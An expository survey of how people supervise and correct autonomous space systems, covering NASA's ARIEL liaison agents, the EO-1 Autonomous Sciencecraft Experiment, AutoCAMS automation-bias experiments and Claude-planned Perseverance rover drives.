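Schreckenghost's group next tried to reduce engineers' need to check the displays. They gave each person a liaison agent, a program that watched for important events and helped that person work with the control software and with colleagues. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues call these programs ARIEL (Attentive Remote Interaction and Execution Liaison) agents in *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*.

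The control engineers began using them in January 2004 to help run the final water-treatment unit. Each week one engineer was responsible for dealing with faults and another was the backup. Before then, the first engineer tried to check the data every four hours when out of the office, and no program would call if something went wrong between checks. Now the engineer's liaison agent sent a message to the office computer or a pager. If the engineer did not respond in time, planning software gave the job to the backup and notified both of them. A shared display showed where each person had last logged in.

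Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe the first few months in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems*. At about 5:30 a.m. on 28 January, the control software lost communication and needed a person to reset it. The liaison agent sent a page, but the batteries in the group's only pager were dead. Other staff reached the laboratory before the engineer and noticed the problem, but they decided not to phone because they assumed the page had gone through. The engineer found out on arriving at work at 9:00.

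The group bought pagers for all the engineers and reminded everyone to phone as well. Without the automatic page, somebody would probably have called that morning. Statler and Connors had warned that people become unwilling to question a machine that seems reliable, and here the staff trusted a notification system that had just gone into service.

The next two alarms, in February and April, were false. The engineer who knew the equipment best could set off the same alarm by accident while working on the control system. To interpret an alarm, colleagues learned to look at the shared display first, and to phone if it showed that this engineer was in the laboratory.

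The group also staged two faults in March. They timed the second for when both the first engineer and the backup were in meetings, one of them away from the site, and gave them no warning. The engineers still resolved the problem in about an hour, but they found the pager messages hard to understand without the information on the main display.

Schreckenghost and colleagues claim only "anecdotal evidence" that the new arrangement shortened recovery times compared with coordinating by phone. That is fair, since they report only one real loss of communication, and the page failed during it. The engineers using the agents were also control specialists, so we can learn little from the trials about how well the agents would have served the water engineers or a crew.

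The group had also designed a service that would let people send commands safely from a distance. It would let only one person at a time control a given part of the system, and it would suspend any automatic activity that conflicted with that person's commands, then restore it afterward. In an emergency, the person could override a refusal. But the trials focused on notifying engineers and assigning them work. Somebody still had to go to the laboratory to reset the control software, and the trip sometimes took up half the time needed for the job.

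## Earth Observing-1 and managers' reluctance to fly intelligent control

Nobody can visit a satellite to reset its software, as engineers could with the water-recovery software in the laboratory. Partly for this reason, NASA rarely flew intelligent systems. Freed and colleagues reported around 2005 that mission managers usually considered such systems an unacceptable risk. The researchers named two partial exceptions. The first was the Remote Agent, which ended up with a much smaller role than its developers had planned. The second was the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software that JPL and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) and then kept in use for years.

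### Choosing what to photograph

NASA launched EO-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for photographing land. One of them, Hyperion, recorded each scene in 220 bands of visible and infrared light. Before ASE, staff chose targets one to two weeks ahead and prepared detailed commands for each day. If a volcano erupted in the meantime, changing the plan took a lot of extra work.

ASE moved much of this work on board. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of Mount Etna. EO-1 receives a list of targets from the ground, and a planner called CASPER schedules a picture of the volcano. An image-analysis program then checks the picture for heat from fresh lava. If it finds any, it gives the planner a new goal, to photograph Etna again; if not, EO-1 does not transmit the picture. With ASE, the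 satellite could respond to an event within hours instead of days.

CASPER makes a schedule by checking the requested activities for conflicts and repairing one conflict at a time. For example, if two observations together need more power than the satellite has, it may move or delete one of them. It then checks again, and stops when no conflicts remain. A second program, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), turns each activity into commands and checks that each command is safe before passing it to the satellite's original flight software.

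### Why ASE flew after the main mission

Freed and colleagues say that NASA allowed ASE aboard only after EO-1 had completed its main mission, but do not say why. Part of the reason is timing, since EO-1 entered its extended mission in January 2002 and the two teams did not begin working together until that fall. Presumably NASA was also more willing to take the risk because the satellite had already met its goals, so losing it would have done less harm than losing a new one.

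Earth Observing-1 was still valuable. The mission had cost more than $100 million, and customers were paying for its pictures. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* (2005) describes the possible loss of the satellite as the experiment's main technical risk. But the report also says that no future mission manager would consider the software unless it had been proven in flight. Managers would not risk a new spacecraft on unproven software, but an old satellite offered a way to test it.

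The engineers ran ASE on EO-1's second computer, which managed the data recorder, and kept it off the one that controlled the satellite. If ASE failed, the likely result was a few lost pictures.

### How the ground could limit ASE

Operators could do more than switch ASE off. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes a program called the flight software bridge, which stood between ASE and the satellite. Operators could use it to block all of ASE's commands or to shut down part or all of ASE. They could also change ASE's goals or send their own commands directly to the satellite.

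EO-1 was in contact with the ground only five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. An operator who wanted to stop ASE might have to wait several hours, so the satellite needed its own protection. Hyperion, for instance, could not stay on for more than 19 minutes without overheating. Whenever CASPER scheduled the instrument to turn on, it therefore also scheduled it to turn off. If the instrument stayed on too long anyway, SCL sent another command to turn it off. As a third safeguard, the original flight software would reject a dangerous command from any source, including a person.

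ASE's reasoning was harder to observe. CASPER reported its status in packets of at most 248 bytes, about the length of two sentences. Each packet showed the latest change to the plan and the conflict that had prompted it, but left out the alternatives CASPER had considered and the heuristics, or rules of thumb, it had used to choose among them. The alternatives went into log files, which operators had to request and sometimes piece together from several contacts. Engineers could use the packets to replay CASPER's decisions on the ground, but an operator watching during a ten-minute contact had little evidence of why CASPER had made them.

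Operators could correct goals and start times while ASE was running. But if a rule in ASE's model of the satellite was wrong, engineers had to upload a new file and restart ASE while the satellite kept running, as Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*.

### What went wrong

By July 2005, ASE had produced about 25 anomalies in 22 months. According to JPL, four of them caused the mission to lose images. The most common cause was an error in the model. The EO-1 team had no highly realistic copy of the satellite to test on, and its simulators made several wrong assumptions.

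Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in detail, though these are not necessarily the four that lost images. In July 2004, EO-1 failed to start sending its pictures during a scheduled contact. The model required the radio transmitter to have the correct voltage before ASE could turn it on, but the voltage reading was valid only once the transmitter was on. Nobody had noticed the error because the test equipment had no real transmitter and the simulation always showed the "on" voltage. Operators started the transmission by hand. No data was lost, because SCL had blocked the erasure of the pictures until the transmission finished.

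In January 2005 the operators caused an anomaly by turning on the satellite's transceiver (its radio) for an unscheduled contact without going through CASPER. CASPER's model allowed the radio to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next planned contact began by turning the radio on. Because the radio was already on, CASPER treated this as a conflict and deleted the contact. The operators later turned the radio off, which removed the conflict, but CASPER did not restore the contact because its scheduled time was too close.

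The operators had done nothing wrong by the standards of ordinary satellite operations. In the life-support tests, engineers had avoided some similar problems by sending manual commands through the control software. The EO-1 team instead removed the rule from the model, after deciding that this posed no risk to the satellite.

The other two anomalies came from false signs of failure. In April 2004 a software bug made it look as if ASE had failed to read an image from the recorder, so ASE canceled the analysis. In February 2005 the computer was too busy to register that an instrument cover had closed, so SCL sent the command again, which did no harm. The satellite was healthy in all four cases, but some of the checks that kept it safe also stopped work that should have gone ahead.

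### Years of use and a smaller budget

ASE passed its formal flight tests in May 2004 and became EO-1's main operations system around the end of that year. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2006) reports more than 4,000 autonomous data collections after the tests. When EO-1 lost the use of two ground stations that normally provided over half its contacts, the team used ASE's planning software to make new schedules within hours. Tech Briefs later reported that ASE had been flying for about a decade and took roughly an hour to analyze an image and respond.

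EO-1's operating budget fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million a year, and JPL credits ASE with about half the reduction. The EO-1 flight team calculated that share by estimating what the same work would cost with and without ASE.

| Work | Without ASE | With ASE |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing commands | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Choosing observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 |
| Total per year | $1,940,000 | $920,000 |

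The estimate drew on EO-1's earlier spending where possible, and the team then operated within the lower budget for at least four months, so it is fairly good evidence for one satellite. JPL's larger claim, that ASE could be worth $113 million over five years, is much weaker. About $108 million of that is a value nobody paid, calculated by assuming that ASE raised the value of EO-1's data to ten times the $2.4 million a year that its pictures were worth.

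Other missions were slower to adopt the planner. By 2006, JPL was preparing the image-analysis software for the Mars Exploration Rovers and the Mars Odyssey orbiter, but left out the planner because the onboard computers were too slow and had too little memory. Even a manager who trusted the planner might still have been unable to fly it.

### Four causes of mistrust

Freed and colleagues wanted to explain why managers did not trust intelligent control enough to fly it. The same causes might also explain why existing systems gave people so few ways to supervise them, but that is a separate question, and any such explanation is an inference.

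Managers were reluctant partly because the software's decisions were hard to inspect. They had difficulty evaluating a system before launch if they could not tell why it chose one action over another. Operators have the same difficulty during flight, which probably explains the lack of supervision as well as the lack of trust. Limited communication made the problem worse on EO-1, where the engineers wanted to report CASPER's heuristics but did not have room in the packet.

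Testing was another problem because it could not cover all the situations the software might encounter. The ASE team identified 38 conditions that could vary, such as whether an instrument was on and when a target came into view. Even with two values for each, there are 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, combinations. At two hours per test, the team had time for about 2,400. It chose tests that varied one or two conditions at a time and added random variations around the values it expected.

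This explains the lack of trust better than the lack of supervision, because people have more reason to want control over software they cannot fully test. But extra controls also require more testing. A single new two-position setting would double the number of combinations to 2³⁹, so developers with little time might leave out controls they would otherwise have liked to include.

Freed and colleagues also blamed research software. They said its quality was unlikely to meet flight standards and that researchers chose its features partly because they needed to publish innovative work. The poor quality explains why managers did not trust the software. The pressure to publish may also help explain why users often could not supervise it, since a new planning method is probably easier to publish than a clear display for operators. ASE's developers were a partial exception, because they published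 papers on their telemetry and their mistakes.

The alternative was software custom-built for one mission, so it would be used for the first time on that mission. This mainly makes the software hard to trust, because nobody yet knows how it fails. It may also make the software harder to supervise. In the water-recovery tests, engineers discovered many of the controls they needed only after months of use, which software on its first mission has not had.

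### The managers' case

Managers had good reasons to be cautious. An airline can test a new autopilot on many flights, with pilots ready to take over, and can end a flight early without losing much. A space agency cannot recall a spacecraft, and if it loses one on the way to another planet, it may wait years for the next launch opportunity. The University of York's *Improving the utilisation of satellites for data capture* adds that engineers cannot test a space system in fully representative conditions before launch.

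A manager might reasonably set a high standard for the software, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that losing a satellite would cost $100 million and that the software saves $1 million a year. The software is then worth flying only if it adds less than a 1% chance per year of losing the satellite. To show this with 95% confidence from flight experience alone, engineers would need about 300 satellite-years without a loss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, whereas the Remote Agent flew for 35 hours. If an older satellite is worth only $20 million, the acceptable risk rises to 5% a year and about 60 satellite-years would be enough, so an old satellite is an easier place to start. The calculation leaves out any scientific gain, and ground tests and independent safeguards also count as evidence.

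The same caution applies to the controls a supervisor would want, because every new command path needs testing and the code behind it can contain errors. Chien and colleagues report that patching ASE's code in flight took considerable effort and created many chances for mistakes. A major new version took three weeks to upload and days to check, during which EO-1 did little other work. The team therefore often worked around a known fault until the next release. Operators' commands can also cause problems, as the deleted radio contact showed.

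When operators shut ASE down, they were left with the original flight software, which had been running since 2000 and whose behavior they knew. A correction leaves the new software running in a condition that engineers may never have tested. A cautious manager could therefore sensibly insist on a reliable off switch and see finer controls as an extra risk, though this is an inference. If so, the supervisor's lack of options would result partly from safety policy, not only from careless design.

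Shutting the software down can itself do damage, as it could have in the life-support tests, and this weakens the argument. The EO-1 team provided more options without losing the satellite, partly by keeping ASE off the main computer and leaving the final safety check to older software.

### Increasing authority in small steps

Freed and colleagues proposed that managers extend the software's authority gradually, starting from the timed commands they already used. In the table, an imaginary rover has orders to photograph a rock at 10:00, measure the air temperature at 10:20 and drive to another rock at 10:30.

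| The software may also decide | What the rover could do |
|---|---|
| Timing | Take the photograph at 10:05 if the camera is still warming up |
| Order | Measure the temperature while the camera warms up |
| Methods | Use a different camera if the first one fails |
| Goals | Skip the temperature measurement if the battery is low |
| Interruptions | Stop driving to photograph a dust storm, then continue |

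With each step, the rover can deal with more situations but becomes harder to predict. A manager can start by allowing only flexible timing and see whether the software handles it well. If something goes wrong, the cause is easier to find because only one kind of decision is new, and the manager can withdraw that permission without giving up the rest. Without these intermediate steps, the manager has to choose between a fixed command sequence and software that makes all five kinds of decision. Freed and colleagues called accepting such software a large leap of faith, and said that asking managers to make it had seldom worked.

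Their proposal extends the adjustable autonomy that engineers had used on the ground. It requires developers to build the software so that people can grant or withdraw each kind of authority separately. This takes more work at the start, and engineers have to test every level of autonomy a mission might use.

The benefits may also come late. Freed warns in *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, another version of the paper, that partial automation can cost more than none. A mission that allows flexible timing may still need all its planners, and must also pay for the software. A manager who sees no savings from this first step could stop there.

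EO-1 followed a similar path, although its team added functions one at a time and didn't follow the five steps exactly. In March 2003 the software could only detect clouds. By July it was carrying out plans CASPER had made on the ground, and in January 2004 it began planning and taking pictures by itself. When the team tested whether ASE could discard cloudy images, it replaced the delete command with a dummy. ASE reported which images it would have deleted, and EO-1 sent them to Earth anyway so people could check whether they were cloudy. The team ran ASE for 100 hours in September 2004 before adopting it full-time.

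This record shows that gradual introduction can work on a real satellite, but not that it works better than other approaches, because nobody introduced the same software all at once on a similar satellite.

### Five professionals' views

Trust in the technology is only one factor in these decisions. In November 2023, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. They asked how companies decide how much a robot should do for itself. The interviewees mentioned technical limits, such as communication delay and slow onboard computers, as well as money, people's willingness to accept new technology and operators' sense of control.

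The participants disagreed about whether autonomy was worth its cost. One compared building it to "spending $100 to save a nickel" and wanted only what a mission strictly needed. Another, who worked on robots for servicing satellites, expected it to pay for itself many times over. These views are compatible, because a company that builds one spacecraft has to recover the whole cost from it, while a company that builds many can spread the cost. EO-1's annual savings are also easier to achieve if someone else has already paid to develop the software.

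Some participants thought people in the industry resisted autonomy because they were used to having humans in control. One company let operators abort a robot's work because this increased their trust, even though aborting at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. Another participant described giving astronauts tasks the system did not need them to do, so they would feel involved in the mission.

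The abort option shows that a control can exist mainly to reassure people. But several participants worried about what people would do with more control, and one feared that an operator under pressure would take over and burn all the propellant. This worry is another possible reason to offer few ways to intervene, though better information might also reduce the danger.

Five interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are. Even if five randomly chosen people all agreed on something, as little as 55% of the profession might share their view, because at that level all five would still agree about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The researchers instead recruited these five through online professional channels, and one researcher sorted their answers into themes. Only one interviewee had worked as a spacecraft operator. Most were engineers who had become managers or executives,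 so the evidence about operators' sense of control comes mostly from people who decide what controls operators will get. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies include more operators.

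## An experiment on operators whose diagnostic assistant fails

The engineers who ran the water-recovery equipment were slow to understand faults once they had stopped watching it, but nobody measured how much the automation contributed to this. A laboratory experiment can measure such an effect by giving people an assistant and then taking it away. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) had people supervise a simulated spacecraft atmosphere with an expert system that gave no help in 10% of the trials.

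### The simulated cabin

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that keeps a cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. The system runs by itself until something breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) uses a revised version with nine possible faults, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected supply by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the supply by hand until the right repair is finished.

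To see a reading, the operator must click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of past values, which then stays visible for ten seconds. The computer records each click, so researchers know what an operator looked at before making a decision. Two to four readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses. In the hardest cases, two faults look alike, and the operator has to change a setting and watch the effect to tell them apart. Meanwhile, the operator must write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. Performance on these extra tasks shows how much attention the operator has to spare.

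### Three levels of automation

Human factors researchers often divide a job like this into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can take over all or part of any stage, and the more it takes over, the higher the level of automation. Lorenz and colleagues compared three levels.

| Level | What the assistant did | What was left to the operator |
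|---|---|---|
| Low | Guided the search for the fault | Making the diagnosis, and choosing and carrying out the recovery |
| Medium | Gave a diagnosis and recommended a recovery | Judging the advice and carrying out the recovery |
| High | Gave a diagnosis and carried out the recovery | Approving or vetoing it |

At the high level, the assistant went ahead with the recovery unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. This is narrower than adjustable autonomy, because operators could not change the assistant's level.

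When the assistant worked, operators diagnosed faults more accurately and quickly, and they reported a lower workload. The trials in which it failed tested a common belief about automation. People who have handed over a task may lose track of what the equipment is doing and get out of practice, so they struggle when they have to take the task back, a problem researchers call out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. Many researchers expected this to get worse as the software did more, so they recommended a medium level of automation that keeps the person involved.

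Lorenz and colleagues, however, found that operators took longer to identify faults without the assistant, and that the time increased more for those used to the medium level than for those used to the high level.

### Time to look at the evidence

The researchers explained this result by examining which readings the operators had looked at while the assistant was still working. Operators at the high level did not have to carry out the recovery, and they used some of the time saved to assess the fault themselves.

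Suppose an oxygen valve starts to leak. At the medium level, the assistant names the leak and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator is busy following those steps while the oxygen level changes. At the high level, the operator can also open the flow reading and the pressure graph and see what a leaking valve looks like. If the assistant is unavailable the next time a valve leaks, the operator who had the high level will have had more practice at recognizing the symptoms.

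Time pressure is another possible explanation. Manzey and colleagues point out that the fixed time for a veto put operators at the high level under different time pressure from the others, and that strong practice effects also make the results hard to interpret. In the earlier example of the coolant pump, checking was worthwhile only if it took little enough time. In this experiment, only operators at the high level could check the readings and lose almost nothing, because approving the recovery early would not have sped it up.

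The advantage was also limited to diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues write that in the 2002 study, as in their own, people who were used to the highest level had more trouble when they went back to manual control.

Even so, the result is good reason to doubt that more automation always makes supervision worse. The effect depends on which work the software takes over and what people do with the time they gain. Lorenz and colleagues added the condition that the interface must let operators sample information efficiently. If the screen had shown only "valve leak, repair in progress", operators at the high level would have had time but nothing to study. This fits Norman's view that missing feedback, rather than automation itself, causes much of the trouble.

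### A later experiment with largely the opposite result

Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation. The students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning to recognize and manage every fault, and all passed a test. On the second day, each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults per block. One group of 14 never had an assistant. The other three groups had one only in the middle three blocks.

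Of the three assistants, one gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and plan. The researchers told the students that the assistant was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis and automatic recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
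| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed a wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Students with an assistant correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with 91% for those without one. Workload fell most when recovery was automatic.

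All three groups received the same diagnoses, but the students with automatic recovery identified faults about eight seconds faster, evidently because they accepted the diagnoses sooner. On the hardest faults, they also did less checking than the other groups. Most looked at the necessary readings but tended not to change a setting to rule out the other possible fault. In 2002, operators at the highest level had done more checking than those at the medium level.

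The approval rule may account for much of the difference. In the later experiment, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, so every second of checking delayed it. This gave students a reason to approve quickly that the other rule did not, even though the two rules look almost the same on a list of automation levels because a person can stop the software under either one.

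In the last block, without the assistants, all three groups identified faults faster than in the first block, with no clear difference between the groups. Students used to automatic recovery had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range by hand, while the other two groups had improved. This evidence, which Manzey and colleagues call weak, suggests that people lose, or fail to develop, the particular skill that the software takes over.

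Most other research agrees with the 2012 experiment. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The 2002 finding is an exception, but a useful one because it suggests a way to reduce these problems.

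### Looking at the evidence and missing the error

Near the end of the fourth block, each assistant gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Of the 42 students with an assistant, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an assistant misdiagnosed the same fault. The level of automation made no significant difference, as the number who followed the wrong diagnosis varied by only one or two people across the three groups with an assistant.

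Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual. Those who missed it spent the same time as when the assistant was right.

A correct diagnosis from the assistant raised students' accuracy by about 9 percentage points over the group without an assistant (from 91% to 100%), and the wrong one lowered it by about 36 (from 93% to 57%). These figures suggest that the assistant improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than roughly one in five of its diagnoses are wrong. However, the 36-point drop is based on a single fault, and people would probably check more carefully if errors were common.

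A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports that last point. All 88 students used the assistant with automatic recovery, and all received a wrong diagnosis at the end. Half had seen it make a mistake at the beginning of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the earlier mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

The researchers stopped the simulation immediately after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the assistant and followed it anyway.

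The early mistake also reduced students' trust in the assistant, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students continued to check more than the others, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92%. Thronesbery and Malin had advised designers to include the software's own errors in test scenarios. These results are a good argument for including them in operators' training as well.

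### Displays and explanations

Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2004), in *Examination of the proximity-compatibility principle in the design of displays*, added a display to AutoCAMS that groups related information. An operator diagnosing a fault has to connect several symptoms to one cause, which is easier if the symptoms appear in one place. But a single gauge is harder to read when other information surrounds it.

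The assistant in this experiment was reliable in 70% of trials. In the rest, two faults occurred together, and the assistant might identify only one, miss a fault because the other hid its symptoms, or give a false diagnosis. The combined display helped operators identify faults only in these difficult trials, but in the same trials they did worse at a secondary task that required reading individual gauges. Testing the display only while the assistant was reliable would have shown no benefit.

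More recent experiments have used Daphne, a virtual assistant for spacecraft crews. In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied how Daphne affected the performance, mental workload and situational awareness of 12 participants dealing with simulated anomalies. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* compares two kinds of explanation. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numbers and a detailed justification in another. Each session included both fairly certain and less certain diagnoses.

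This design separates how good the assistant's evidence is from how well the assistant presents it, which the AutoCAMS experiments do not do. A detailed justification may help an operator judge a diagnosis, but it cannot supply evidence the assistant does not have. The students who opened the right readings and missed the contradiction are another reason for caution, since people can also overlook an explanation.

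### From students to flight controllers

AutoCAMS is more realistic than most laboratory tasks because operators have to understand a system and do several things at once. But its faults are much easier to diagnose than many real ones. The students had learned every possible fault in advance, and each fault had its own symptoms. The controllers on STS-62 had to work out the possible causes for themselves. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault might depend more on an assistant, or might be quicker to doubt it.

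The students also worked with the assistant for hours, whereas a flight controller might use one for years. Manzey and colleagues think their experiment may therefore underestimate how much skill people lose. However, people may retain more skill than researchers expect. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task and retested 17 of them eight months later, with no practice in between. Performance showed no general decline, although people dealing with complex faults concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others.

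It is also uncertain whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no such effect among expert operators performing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the idea. If experts are less affected, results from students exaggerate the danger of high levels of automation.

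The 2002 experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about correction. It tested what people could do after losing the assistant, which is close to what happens when a supervisor switches it off, so they had no diagnosis to correct in those trials. The 2012 experiment came closer to testing correction, because students could reject a wrong diagnosis and order a different repair. But they could not tell the assistant that a sensor was faulty and have it try again, as the flight controller in the pump example needed to do. To measure the value of that ability, researchers would have to compare people who could only reject a diagnosis with people who could also change the information behind it.

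*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype with some of the necessary features. When the cause of a problem is unclear, a crew member or a robot can collect more evidence, for example by inspecting a connection that telemetry does not cover. The software then revises its hypotheses, and the crew must authorize any response. The software also keeps observations separate from inferences so the crew can tell them apart. The developers have shown that the parts work together, but they have not yet shown that the prototype helps people diagnose faults better. They suggest measuring accuracy, workload, trust and decision quality in a simulated habitat, and testing what happens when evidence is missing, late or contradictory.

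## Perseverance rover drives planned with a language model

The operators in these experiments had to judge a diagnosis while a fault was still developing, but people who plan drives for a Mars rover can check the plan before the rover moves. In December 2025, JPL had a language model plan two drives for Perseverance, the rover that NASA landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. Nobody can read the model's reasoning line by line.

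JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December, the mission's 1,707th and 1,709th Martian days, or sols. The model was Anthropic's Claude, which can analyze both images and text. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the total as about 400 meters, although JPL's figures add up to 456.

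JPL calls these the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence. That is true of the waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Perseverance's own software had already been choosing the path between waypoints for years, as it did on these drives.

### From orbital images to commands

For 28 years, people had drawn the routes for NASA's Mars rovers. Mars is too far away for drivers to steer a rover by joystick, so the drivers, also called rover planners, study the terrain, sketch a route, send it to the rover and learn the result later. They usually place waypoints no more than 100 meters apart. A mistake can strand a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009.

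JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analyzed pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, along with slope data for the terrain. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-meter segments, and reviewed and revised the draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Mars Exploration Rovers.

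The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover that the mission uses every day. It modeled more than 500,000 variables to project the rover's position, predict hazards and check that the commands would work with the flight software. Engineers also reviewed the route, and the drivers made small changes before the team sent the commands to Mars.

JPL reports that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, while Anthropic reports that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures from the rover's cameras. JPL's more detailed description of the analysis mentions only orbital pictures and slope data, so Anthropic's version is probably right. The difference matters because the only correction that either organization describes was based on the ground-level pictures.

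### Where people could intervene

The drivers could examine the route, but it is unclear from either account whether they read Claude's revisions or whether Claude gave a reason for each waypoint. A reviewer who could not see Claude's reasoning might know that the path passed to the left of a boulder field but not whether Claude had recognized the boulders or gone left by chance.

The drivers could also edit the plan, or reject it and draw their own, because nothing reached the rover until the team sent it. Neither account mentions a rejected plan.

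Stopping the rover once it had set off was much harder. The rover averaged about 1.6 meters a minute during its two-and-a-half-hour drive on 10 December, and a radio signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. If a driver had sent a stop command as soon as a worrying picture arrived, the rover would have traveled about 65 meters between taking the picture and receiving the command. Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (2024) that the team normally sends commands only once per sol. Only the rover's own software could therefore stop it quickly.

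Wang, Deng and colleagues argue in their review *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) that designers must specify who can approve and cancel an action, and what the robot may do when help arrives too late. For these drives, people approved the route beforehand and the rover had to deal with whatever it met on the way.

### Correcting the route between the ripples

At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

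Splitting a route into shorter segments can keep the rover closer to a curved corridor. Suppose the corridor follows a circle of radius R = 25 meters, and the rover drives straight between points L meters apart. The middle of each segment then cuts inside the curve by about L²/(8R). For a ten-meter segment this is 100/200 = 0.5 meters, which might put a wheel on a ripple. If a driver adds one pair of coordinates halfway along the curve, each segment is about five meters long and the error falls to about 12 centimeters. The rest of the route stays the same.

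Correcting Claude would take much more work, because no single line in the model sets the distance from a ripple. Engineers could give it the ground-level pictures, reword its instructions or train it further, and then request a new route. But the new route might differ in places where the old one was fine, so the drivers would have to review all of it again. The drivers could change the route because each instruction was readable and had a limited effect. The flight controller in Malin's nitrogen test could change the program easily for much the same reason.

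The drivers could correct Claude's path without knowing why Claude had chosen it, because they only needed better evidence about the ground. In NASA's 1991 example, by contrast, an operator had to understand a program's reasoning in order to redirect it. However, the drivers' edit corrected only one route and did not address the cause, so Claude could make the same choice at the next corridor unless the engineers changed what they gave it.

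### What the rover decided for itself

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, photographs the terrain as the rover drives, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course between waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover had covered more than 45 kilometers by October 2026, over 90% of it with AutoNav. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes the rover crossing a boulder field half a kilometer wide. Planners mapped the general route and AutoNav handled the details, and the crossing took about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed.

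ENav, the software that picks the path, can look for hazards up to 50 feet (15 meters) ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how ENav selects a path in two stages and checks conservatively for collisions, allowing for wheel slip.

People can study the rover's choices of path only afterward. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the 10 December drive, showing the paths the rover evaluated from moment to moment and the track it took. JPL made the animation with Caspian, a tool that helps drivers understand why the rover chose one path over another. The drivers can use what they learn on the next drive.

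Drivers therefore have to control AutoNav mainly through the waypoints and settings they send beforehand. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes one such setting, the highest hazard rating that a rover may drive over. Engineers set it on a test rover on Earth, which ran a modified version of Perseverance's flight software. If the rover tries to cross ground with a higher rating, the software triggers a fault.

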